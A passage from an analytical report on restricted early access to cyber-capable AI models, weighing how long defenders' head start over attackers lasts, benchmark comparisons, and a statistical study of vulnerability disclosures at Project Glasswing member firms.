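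A company can also approve many more users. In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams through identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A programme of that size still excludes people, but the company no longer has to choose a few favoured users.

The best reply is that the head start now covers much less than it did in April. Glasswing's first members had a stronger model for every kind of work, whereas today's approved users have an advantage mainly in the work that Fable 5.2 blocks. A bank's access to Mythos 5.2 therefore puts a small accounting firm at little disadvantage. A small security firm is at a greater disadvantage because the blocked work is its business. How much this distorts competition among security firms depends on whether approved firms build products that others cannot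 match.

### Access without staff

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon helped develop the 2025 framework for differential access, so their criticism comes from supporters of the general idea. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares early access to a pandemic lockdown. Both provide time, but that time is of little use unless somebody spends it producing and distributing a vaccine or, for AI, its equivalent.

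Ee and Kraprayoon are most concerned about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run critical systems with too few security staff. A hospital that receives access to a strong model still has to supervise it, connect it to existing systems and avoid interrupting care. It also has to test each patch, since a faulty one can do serious damage, as when an update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Understaffed organisations have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had more attractive targets. Ee and Kraprayoon fear that this will change as AI makes attacks cheaper.

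Commey's model includes a formula for the same problem. An organisation with early access benefits from the head start only if it finishes deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the model's public release. The chance of this is

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

where *m* is the organisation's deployment rate per year, *s* is the attackers' substitution rate and *t* is the length of the head start in years. The fraction is the chance that the organisation finishes before the attackers when neither has a deadline. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the head start ends.

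The table uses Commey's rate of 0.95 for attackers. His own deployment rate is 2.5, or about five months on average. The other two rates are illustrations of a fast organisation and a slow one.

| Average time to deploy | Three-month head start | One-year head start | Unlimited head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (*m* = 4) | 57% | 80% | 81% |
| 5 months (*m* = 2.5) | 42% | 70% | 72% |
| 12 months (*m* = 1) | 20% | 44% | 51% |

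With a three-month head start, the fast organisation is nearly three times as likely to succeed as the slow one. The attackers' speed matters much less over such a short period. If they needed six months on average instead of about thirteen, the fast organisation's chance would fall from 57% to 52% and the slow one's from 20% to 18%. The deployment times of small organisations are unknown, so the table cannot show which row describes a typical clinic or water utility. It does show why a company that can approve only a few users might prefer well-staffed ones, and why a short head start is of little use to organisations with fewer staff.

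This problem does not by itself support wider release. A hospital that cannot use a model under early access will probably not be able to use it after general release either, but some attackers will. When Commey added a delay between publication and effective use, immediate publication with safeguards beat the defender-first period only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did. Saxe's case for openness therefore depends on defenders adopting AI quickly, and Ee and Kraprayoon's evidence suggests that many of the most exposed defenders will not.

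The companies have responded by putting the model inside tools that defenders already have. In August, Anthropic began working with security firms to run Mythos 5 in their products. It also made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. This removes the need for AI expertise, but someone must still review and approve each Claude Security patch. At launch, Mythos scans were available only on Enterprise plans, and only to organisations with their own code to scan.

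Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that commercial products alone will reach the weakest defenders. Hospitals and utilities are a small and fragmented market, so security firms have little incentive to build for them. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to organise and pay for much of the work. They still support restricted access as a way to gain time, but acknowledge that it delays useful products, makes the companies' claims harder to check and separates organisations that have the best AI from those that do not.

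### Where the two sides disagree

Better evidence could settle most of the dispute, but who should choose the first users also depends on whom people trust with that power.

| Question | Selective access looks better if | It looks worse if |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the head start last? | Attackers need many months to obtain an equivalent | Open-weight or rival models close the gap before most patches are installed |
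| What do the first users achieve? | They fix serious flaws in software that many others use | They find flaws faster than their staff can fix them |
| Do small organisations become safer? | Patches and services from approved firms reach them | Their main weaknesses are bad settings and old software that nobody updates |
| Do prices and usage limits favour large buyers? | Small customers can afford enough use to protect themselves | Discounts and higher limits extend large firms' advantage after general release |
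| Do small firms catch up? | They adopt the technology soon after it goes on general sale | Early users build skills and products that late users cannot match |
| Does early access distort competition? | The advantage is brief or limited to a few kinds of work | Approved firms take customers from equally good firms that the AI company rejected |
| Who should choose the first users? | The AI company applies clear criteria and corrects its mistakes | Commercial interests or political pressure decide who gets access |

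## How long the head start lasts

The value of a head start depends on how soon everyone else, including attackers, gets something equally good. Landolt et al. and Commey both had to assume how long that would take. Government testers and independent researchers have since measured parts of it, and they found a much smaller gap in ordinary work than in hacking.

### How much better the restricted model was

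*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the most direct comparison. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, two models on public sale, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 component. For each one, the model receives an unpatched copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 goals, ranging in difficulty from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution). The score is the percentage of goals achieved across all 41 flaws. The table adds two more of CAISI's tests: CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

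| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing members | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Any customer | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |

CAISI switched off the companies' outer filters for these tests, so GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would give public customers less help with hacking than they gave in the tests. PortBench is closer to what an ordinary software firm does, and on it GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within the margin of error. A software firm outside Glasswing that used GPT-5.5 was therefore probably not far behind a member, even before Fable 5 came out.

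The average exploit score understates the difference because a model earns points for partial progress, while an attacker, or a tester hired to imitate one, usually needs the complete exploit. Anthropic reported in May that every model it compared could at least reach or trigger the flaws, but that only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any further progress inside the protected area around V8's memory. The next big obstacle was breaking out of that area. Under the benchmark's original scoring, according to The Decoder, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two.

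Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the results since early 2025 (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Mythos Preview arrived about 7 months earlier than the trend predicted, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months earlier. Because these figures compare each model with the trend, rivals could need more or less than 7 months to match Mythos Preview.

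The index mostly measures exploit development. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms.

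OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within three months. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a security vendor's blog post, repeats OpenAI's own ExploitBench figures of 73.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2 for Mythos Preview and 78.0 for Mythos 5. These are on a different scale from CAISI's. Sol has been on general sale since July, but its public version refuses nearly all advanced security requests, so most customers cannot use the ability the score measures.

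### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter most for how long the security head start lasts, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Researchers estimate how far they lag behind closed models by finding the closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Two later estimates cover newer models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index, and AISI published *Kimi K3.1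 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December.

| Tester and type of test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 (June) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
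| Barry, security index | GLM-5.3 (August) | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, downloadable in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4–5 months |

The lag in general ability is similar. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. At first they repeated only part of it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and the British and American institutes tested it together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete that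 attack. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on 20.

Opinions differ more about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the company's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached CyberGym's ceiling, so the win there is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has found for an openly available model.

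At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". That would make the head start over attackers about five months long. Barry's estimate points to a longer one, because six or seven months before August was January or February, before Mythos Preview came out in April. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of GLM-5.3. But Fasano and colleagues mainly argued that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, which a model can do without matching Mythos Preview on every test.

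Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearer evidence. AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model than Mythos Preview, and anyone has been able to download it since November. On this measure, the head start that began in April lasted about seven months. In mid-2026, CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reported that most assessments expected China to have such models in just under a year, if it did not have them already. The fastest competitor also caught up slightly sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic forecast in June.

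But by November the companies had stronger models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, with better security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' security safeguards, so the result shows what OpenAI could give approved defenders rather than what the public can use. Each lead has lasted well under a year, but a defender whose approval carries over to each new model can stay roughly four to seven months ahead of the open-weight models.

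### The wait for an equivalent

Ordinary customers waited nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement for Fable 5, and 13 days for GPT-5.6. The actual lead varied between Glasswing members. Mosk (2026) points out in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the launch partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their lead was closer to three months. Organisations that joined on 2 June had a lead of only a week.

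Fable 5 closed the gap for general work because it uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The gap remains for firms that write exploits to test their clients' defences. They have been waiting since April, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a date for releasing an unrestricted version to everyone. Meanwhile, they can apply for approval or use an open-weight model. Open-weight models are a much better option than they were in the spring because of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a firm must run that very large model itself or find a host whose rules allow the work.

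By contrast, Z.ai gave vetted security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the model for everyone, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This kept the wait short for excluded security firms, but also for attackers.

### What makes a lead last

Some benefits of early access continue after everyone has the model. The most durable is probably a fixed flaw, which attackers who get a strong model later cannot exploit. Glasswing members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during the head start, according to Fasano and colleagues, though each one still needed a patch. Even a published fix can help attackers until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet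 delivered to Firefox users, using about $1,000 of computing. The benefit therefore lasts for people who keep their software up to date, but people who update late may end up worse off.

Some of what early users learn also lasts. Staff who have used a model for nine weeks know which tasks it does well and how to check its answers, and much of this should carry over to the next version. But competitors have been able to learn the same things since June, helped by what the first users published. None of the studies cited here measured how much the early learning still mattered by the end of the year.

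Joint development is harder for latecomers to copy. An early user can tell the AI company what does not work and may get a feature or a partnership in return. The security firms that began running Mythos 5 inside their own products in August are in this position. A bank that only uses the model to check its own code has less to gain from one.

Early users can also win customers. If a firm delivers work faster in May and signs a three-year contract, the contract continues long after its rivals have Fable. This matters most where switching suppliers is expensive or inconvenient.

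A head start shrinks mainly because good substitutes appear, as GPT-5.5 did for ordinary software work. Falling prices also help latecomers. After Anthropic's price cuts, an approved firm that starts now can process about three times as much text with Mythos for the same money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, which was released four months later.

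The first users can also lose part of their lead by adopting slowly. A large company may spend weeks on legal and security checks before its staff can use a new model. Faster work at one stage does not necessarily speed up the whole job. Mosk cites research on coding tools in which the gains were smaller for releasing software than for writing it, because people still had to do the steps in between.

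### What nine weeks are worth

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that early access raises productivity by a fraction *g* on a share *s* of a firm's work for *w* weeks. The extra output, as a fraction of a year's output, is

*g* × *s* × *w*/52

With a 25% gain on 20% of the work for nine weeks, this is 0.25 × 0.20 × 9/52, or about 0.9%.

The 25% is a plausible figure for a new tool. Mosk cites three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. But those experiments compared having an assistant with having none, and a firm that Anthropic left out in April could still buy other strong models, so the real advantage was probably smaller. All three employers were large, so a small firm's gain could be quite different.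 The 20% is only an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Case | Gain | Share of work | Length | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 25% | 20% | 9 weeks | 0.9% |
| Firm needs 4 weeks to start using the model | 25% | 20% | 5 weeks | 0.5% |
| Rivals already have a good public model | 5% | 20% | 9 weeks | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 preview | 25% | 20% | 13 days | 0.2% |
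| Security-testing firm, 7 April to 1 December | 25% | 80% | 34 weeks | 13% |

The last row is close to a worst case because it assumes that the excluded competitor found no substitute in that time. Even half that advantage would be large enough for clients to notice. The other firms could lose more than this through one badly planned project.

A firm can keep gaining sales after its head start ends if it uses its extra capacity to win customers who stay. For a firm with $10 million in annual sales, a one-time gain of 0.9% is about $90,000. If the firm instead wins customers worth 1% of its sales, or $100,000 a year, and loses a fifth of the remaining business each year, its total sales to those customers over time are $100,000 ÷ 0.2, or $500,000. If it loses half each year, the total is $200,000. These figures are sales, not profits, and a competitor that loses the customers loses the same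 amount in sales.

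## What Project Glasswing did to security at the firms that joined

Most of the gains from a head start are hard to observe from outside, but vulnerabilities are recorded publicly. Each CVE entry lists its publication date and the affected vendor, and vendors' security notices often name who found the vulnerability. Mosk used these records to measure what changed at thirteen Glasswing members after they got access to Claude Mythos Preview. His data include all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, and he identified the finder for 73%.

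### How the comparison works

To separate the effect of Mythos Preview from other changes in 2026, such as better public models and a surge of interest in finding bugs with AI, Mosk compared the change in members' published flaws after April with the change at other firms over the same period. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose members go from 30 published flaws a month to 90, while the comparison firms go from 10 to 15. The members' count has tripled and the other firms' count has grown by half, so the members' count has doubled relative to the others (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2). The method attributes that doubling to access, which is right only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

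The thirteen members are the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese control from all its models, so no firm in this group could gain access later and blur the comparison. The main analysis runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch. For each firm and month, Mosk estimated

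log(1 + *N*) = *a* + *d* + *β* × *access* + error

where *N* is the number of flaws in the firm's products that became public that month, *a* is the firm's usual level, *d* is the change common to all firms in that month, and *access* is 1 once the firm has joined and 0 before. Adding 1 to *N* allows for months with no flaws. The coefficient *β* measures the extra growth at members, and the percentage increase is exp(*β*) − 1.

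The Chinese firms are an imperfect match. They are much smaller, and two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than 40% of their flaws. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules after April, Chinese flaw counts would have fallen and the members' growth would have looked larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, and the number of independent researchers credited on Chinese products rose from 50 to 57 a month. He cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

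### What changed at the member firms

The estimate of *β* was 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 120% in published flaws, or about 36 more a month per member, from an average of 29. High-impact flaws, meaning those that could do more damage than the median CVE, rose by about 150%. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that crash a program. The increase was therefore not limited to the kinds of flaw that AI already found easily.

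The extra flaws also seem to have been new discoveries. A vendor reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a flaw, and the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. If members had been publishing a backlog of old reports, that time should have grown.

The clearest sign that Mythos Preview itself made a difference is that members' own security teams found about 32 published flaws a month per firm after the launch, up from 4 before it. But reports from outside researchers, who did not have the model, also tripled, from 18 to 54. The internal teams account for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths if flaws that the vendor lists without crediting anyone count as internal.

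The firms varied widely around the averages. The table shows how many flaws became public each month in the products of some members and some firms that were not launch partners.

| Firm | Launch partner? | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Yes | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | Yes | 56 | 59 | 129 |
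| IBM | No, joined in May | 48 | 49 | 244 |
| Linux Foundation | Yes | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| JPMorganChase | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle | No | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | No | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Intel | No | 26 | 13 | 18 |
| Cloudflare | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Microsoft and Google account for about two thirds of the members' flaws since June. This is why the simple average per member nearly quadrupled, from 29 to 116, while Mosk's main estimate, which weights every firm equally, is closer to a doubling. When he gave more weight to firms with many flaws, the increase was about 210%.

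At the other end of the table, the Linux Foundation barely changed. JPMorganChase published nothing, since its code is mainly for its own use, so the study cannot measure what a bank gained. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped an unnamed member bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

### Members against similar firms

The comparison with Chinese firms is a poor guide to what American and European firms lost by not being members. Chinese firms could not use any Claude model, but American and European non-members could still buy Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. Mosk therefore made a second comparison, with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not launch partners: nine security vendors, six software firms, six chip and networking companies and five banks.

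The table shows this result alongside the main one and some of Mosk's checks. The last column gives the 95% range implied by his standard errors.

| Comparison | *β* | Increase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, to September | 0.784 | 119% | 46% to 228% |
| Same, allowing for members' own upward trend since 2024 | 0.687 | 99% | 32% to 199% |
| Same, with a separate effect for Opus 4.6 from February | 0.486 | 63% | 3% to 158% |
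| Chinese firms, pretending the launch was in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% | −21% to 18% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May | 0.339 | 40% | −5% to 107% |

Members published about 40% more flaws than similar firms, but the data are also compatible with no effect. A different test, which estimates the effect separately for each member and checks whether the average is above zero, gives stronger evidence of an effect. If there were no effect, a result this strong would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

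The estimate is probably lower partly because it covers only two months of access for the launch partners and one for IBM. Mosk had to stop in May because some of the 26 may have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted on 2 June. Members' lead over the Chinese firms was also modest in their first two months (0.24 and 0.52 on the same scale as *β*), but it later reached as much as 1.06. These data can't show whether the lead over similar Western firms would have grown in the same way.

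The comparison group also seems to have included at least one firm with access. Anthropic admitted other organisations in April besides the launch partners, and Cloudflare, one of Mosk's 26 firms, was apparently among them, since Anthropic's May update presents Cloudflare's results as those of a partner. Including such firms in the comparison group makes the members' advantage look smaller than it was.

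Oracle's case is harder to interpret. Since June, its products have had more published flaws than those of any launch partner. In its update, Anthropic listed Oracle among the companies that were fixing flaws much faster, but did not say whether Oracle had the model.

Judging by the check on Opus 4.6, however, a good part of the surge probably came from models that anybody could buy. Mosk assigns the 63% in the table to Mythos Preview and a further 57% to the period that began in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to all customers. Excluded Western firms could have benefited from that release too. Some of the 57% may also be due to Mythos Preview, since the launch partners were already using it in March. But according to VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, the Firefox team at Mozilla, another Glasswing participant, had been finding flaws with frontier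 models since February.

Epoch AI (2026) looked at the same surge without a comparison group. It counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs reported by 21 well-known organisations in June and about 2,500 in July. The most in any month before the Mythos announcement was about 490. The totals mix launch partners, such as Microsoft and Google, with other firms, such as Adobe, Intel and SAP. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly explain some of the increase, and greater interest in looking for bugs may explain some too.

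Neither study measures the gap between members and small firms. All of Mosk's 26 comparison firms are large, so the 40% figure is the advantage of very large firms over other large ones. His data also contain thousands of other vendors, from Samsung to developers of website plugins, but he does not separate them by size. Their published flaws also rose, especially after June. A software company with ten employees might have fallen further behind the members than the 26 firms did, because it had nobody to run even the public models, or it might hardly have fallen behind, because it had little code to check.

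### Fixing the flaws, and whether attackers used them

Mosk found that members did not become slower at fixing reported flaws than other vendors, although a firm that finds twice as many flaws could take longer to fix each one. He tested this with 658 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' discoveries to vendors and publishes them once a fix is out. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He also checked Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package other people's software and did not have Mythos Preview. Their median time to ship a fix for a member's flaw stayed at one day.

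Both tests include only flaws that somebody has fixed or published. The results show that the published part of the work kept its pace, but a backlog of waiting flaws could have been growing at the same time. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of members' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Members together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

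Mosk thinks the share of published flaws that attackers use fell because members published more flaws, not because attackers did less damage. If attackers use 6 of 400 published flaws, the share is 1.5%. If members then publish 1,000 and attackers still use 6, the share falls to 0.6%, but the damage is the same. He calls the decline suggestive because it rests on only thirteen members. It is statistically significant after one month but not after three when members are compared with the Chinese firms, and after three months but not after one when they are compared with the 26 large firms.

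The same dilution affects zero-days, which in this study are flaws that attackers were already using when the vendor published them. Their share fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms, but their number stayed at around four a month. A flaw that a model finds by reading code is almost by definition not one discovered through an attack, so adding many such flaws lowers the zero-day share even if the number of zero-days stays the same.

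Early access could still prevent attacks, even though these data do not yet show it. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. If members have been removing flaws that attackers would have found later, the number used should start to fall in 2027. With only four a month, it would take a while to distinguish even a large fall from chance.

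The number of members' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 large firms, in line with the rise in published flaws.

### Researchers outside the member firms

Large software vendors run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. Many of these outsiders work alone, and they are the smallest participants whose results Mosk could follow individually. When a vendor starts searching its own code with a strong model, it competes with these outsiders for the same flaws.

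Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had found at least one flaw published in 2024 and did not work for a member. He measured each one's exposure to the new competition as the share of their 2024 findings that were in members' code. The average share was 14%, and 981 people and teams had more than half of their findings in members' code.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and were as likely as before to report something in a given month. The total number of flaws they reported may have risen, although that estimate is weaker. They seem to have moved to code where they had less competition.

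The change is small in absolute terms, because most people in the data report a flaw only occasionally. The 981 most exposed researchers each report about one fewer flaw in members' code every two years. The decline may also have begun earlier, since these researchers were already reporting gradually fewer flaws in members' code during 2025.

The 57% is a relative figure. The total number of outside reports to members tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited finding in 2024. Mosk does not explain where these newcomers came from. Public AI models may have helped beginners find their first flaws, which would mean that experienced researchers faced new competition from two sides.

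Mosk also has no data on income. A researcher who moves from Microsoft's code to a smaller vendor's may find as many flaws but earn much less if that vendor pays lower bounties or none. The smaller vendor gets an experienced person looking at its code. Mosk counts this as a benefit that spread beyond the members, and it is the most direct evidence in the study that firms without access gained something. He does not report the size of the vendors that received the extra attention.

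### The flaws that nobody has published

Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional published flaws a month across the thirteen members. But Anthropic wrote on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month, and that most of the partners had found hundreds each. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

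Most of these flaws were still secret at that point, largely because the industry convention is for finders to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The delay gives users time to update. On that schedule, flaws found in April should have been published by July or August, and they probably account for some of the rise after June.

But the number of flaws found kept growing faster than the number published. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws. Of these and about 5,500 others from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, more than 33,000 had been rated high or critical so far. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expected the true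 effect to be at least five times higher. The thirteen firms in Mosk's study had about 9,000 published flaws of every severity from April to September. The two figures cover different groups, since Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations by then, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain all of it.

By May, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, yet Mosk's data contain no published Cloudflare flaws for April or May. A flaw in a company's own servers often never gets a CVE number, because the company can fix it without customers having to install anything. Customers of such a company may therefore be safer than the public record suggests.

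Other unpublished flaws are probably still unpatched, and nobody outside the member firms knows how many. These are the more worrying part of the backlog because the firms have lost most of their head start. An attacker can now search for the same flaws with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, points out that outsiders can check only the part of the project that Anthropic handles itself, its scans of open-source projects. The article was replying to a much harsher assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In it, Patrick Garrity compared the 37,966 findings that Anthropic listed on 2 November with the 217 it had marked as fixed, and called the result a staggering failure. He noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September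 but only 15 fixes.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the 37,966 are candidates, which Anthropic counts before anybody has checked them (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). A fairer measure is the share of flaws known to maintainers that have a patch. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) put this at 629 of 5,087 across 680 projects, or 12%. The 629 is nearly three times the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed list, a mismatch Garrity had already found in September.

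Twelve per cent is still low. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic could reasonably point out that the 90 days had barely begun. That explained much less by November, although new reports had kept arriving. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and others now receive unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner. Of 34 such reports, the curl project dismissed 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

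Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But two cases are too few to show whether these flaws were less dangerous than others, since attackers exploited only about 1% of all the CVEs in Mosk's data within two or three months.

Companies have patched their own code much faster than open-source projects have. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

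## Whether small organisations become safer too

The case for giving large suppliers early access depends heavily on the idea that their fixes also protect small customers. However, nobody has measured how much safer small organisations became after April 2026. The main surveys that report results by organisation size were conducted in 2025, before Project Glasswing began. They show how prepared small organisations were to receive the fixes, but not whether the fixes helped.

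### How protection reaches a small office

Automatic updates are the simplest way for small organisations to become safer. Windows, phones and web browsers download most fixes by themselves, so an office only has to leave the setting on and restart its machines. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect even organisations with poor security to benefit this way once leading software companies get better at patching their own code.

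Hosted services need even less from the customer. If a firm keeps its email and accounts on a supplier's computers, the supplier installs the fix once for all its customers. Murphy and Stone note that suppliers of hosted software fix flaws much faster than organisations that run software on their own machines.

Small organisations can also hire an outside firm to look after their security. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses. Among those with 10 to 49 employees, 64% had an outside security provider. One construction company told the interviewers that its provider had begun to search its systems for vulnerabilities and fix them.

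A supplier with early access can help many such providers at once. SonicWall, which sells security products for the edge of a network, joined Project Glasswing and uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own software. Riddles writes in *Defenders Deserve Better AI Too* that the company has more than 17,000 partners, including firms that manage security for small businesses. Riddles writes for SonicWall and doesn't say how many flaws the company has found, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

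Large customers also push their suppliers to improve their security. Between the last two DSIT surveys, the share of large UK businesses that required their suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21% to 41%. Over the same period, the share of small businesses with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, rose from 5% to 12%. One small IT business said it was looking into the certificate purely because clients were asking for it.

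Attacks can also spread through these connections. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* analysed more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. A third party, such as a software or service supplier, was involved in 48% of them, and in 55% of those at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

### Late patches

Verizon measured how long organisations take to fix flaws in a US government catalogue of those that attackers have already exploited. The more than 13,000 organisations it studied fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon mainly blames the number of flaws, which rose from 11 to 16 for the median organisation.

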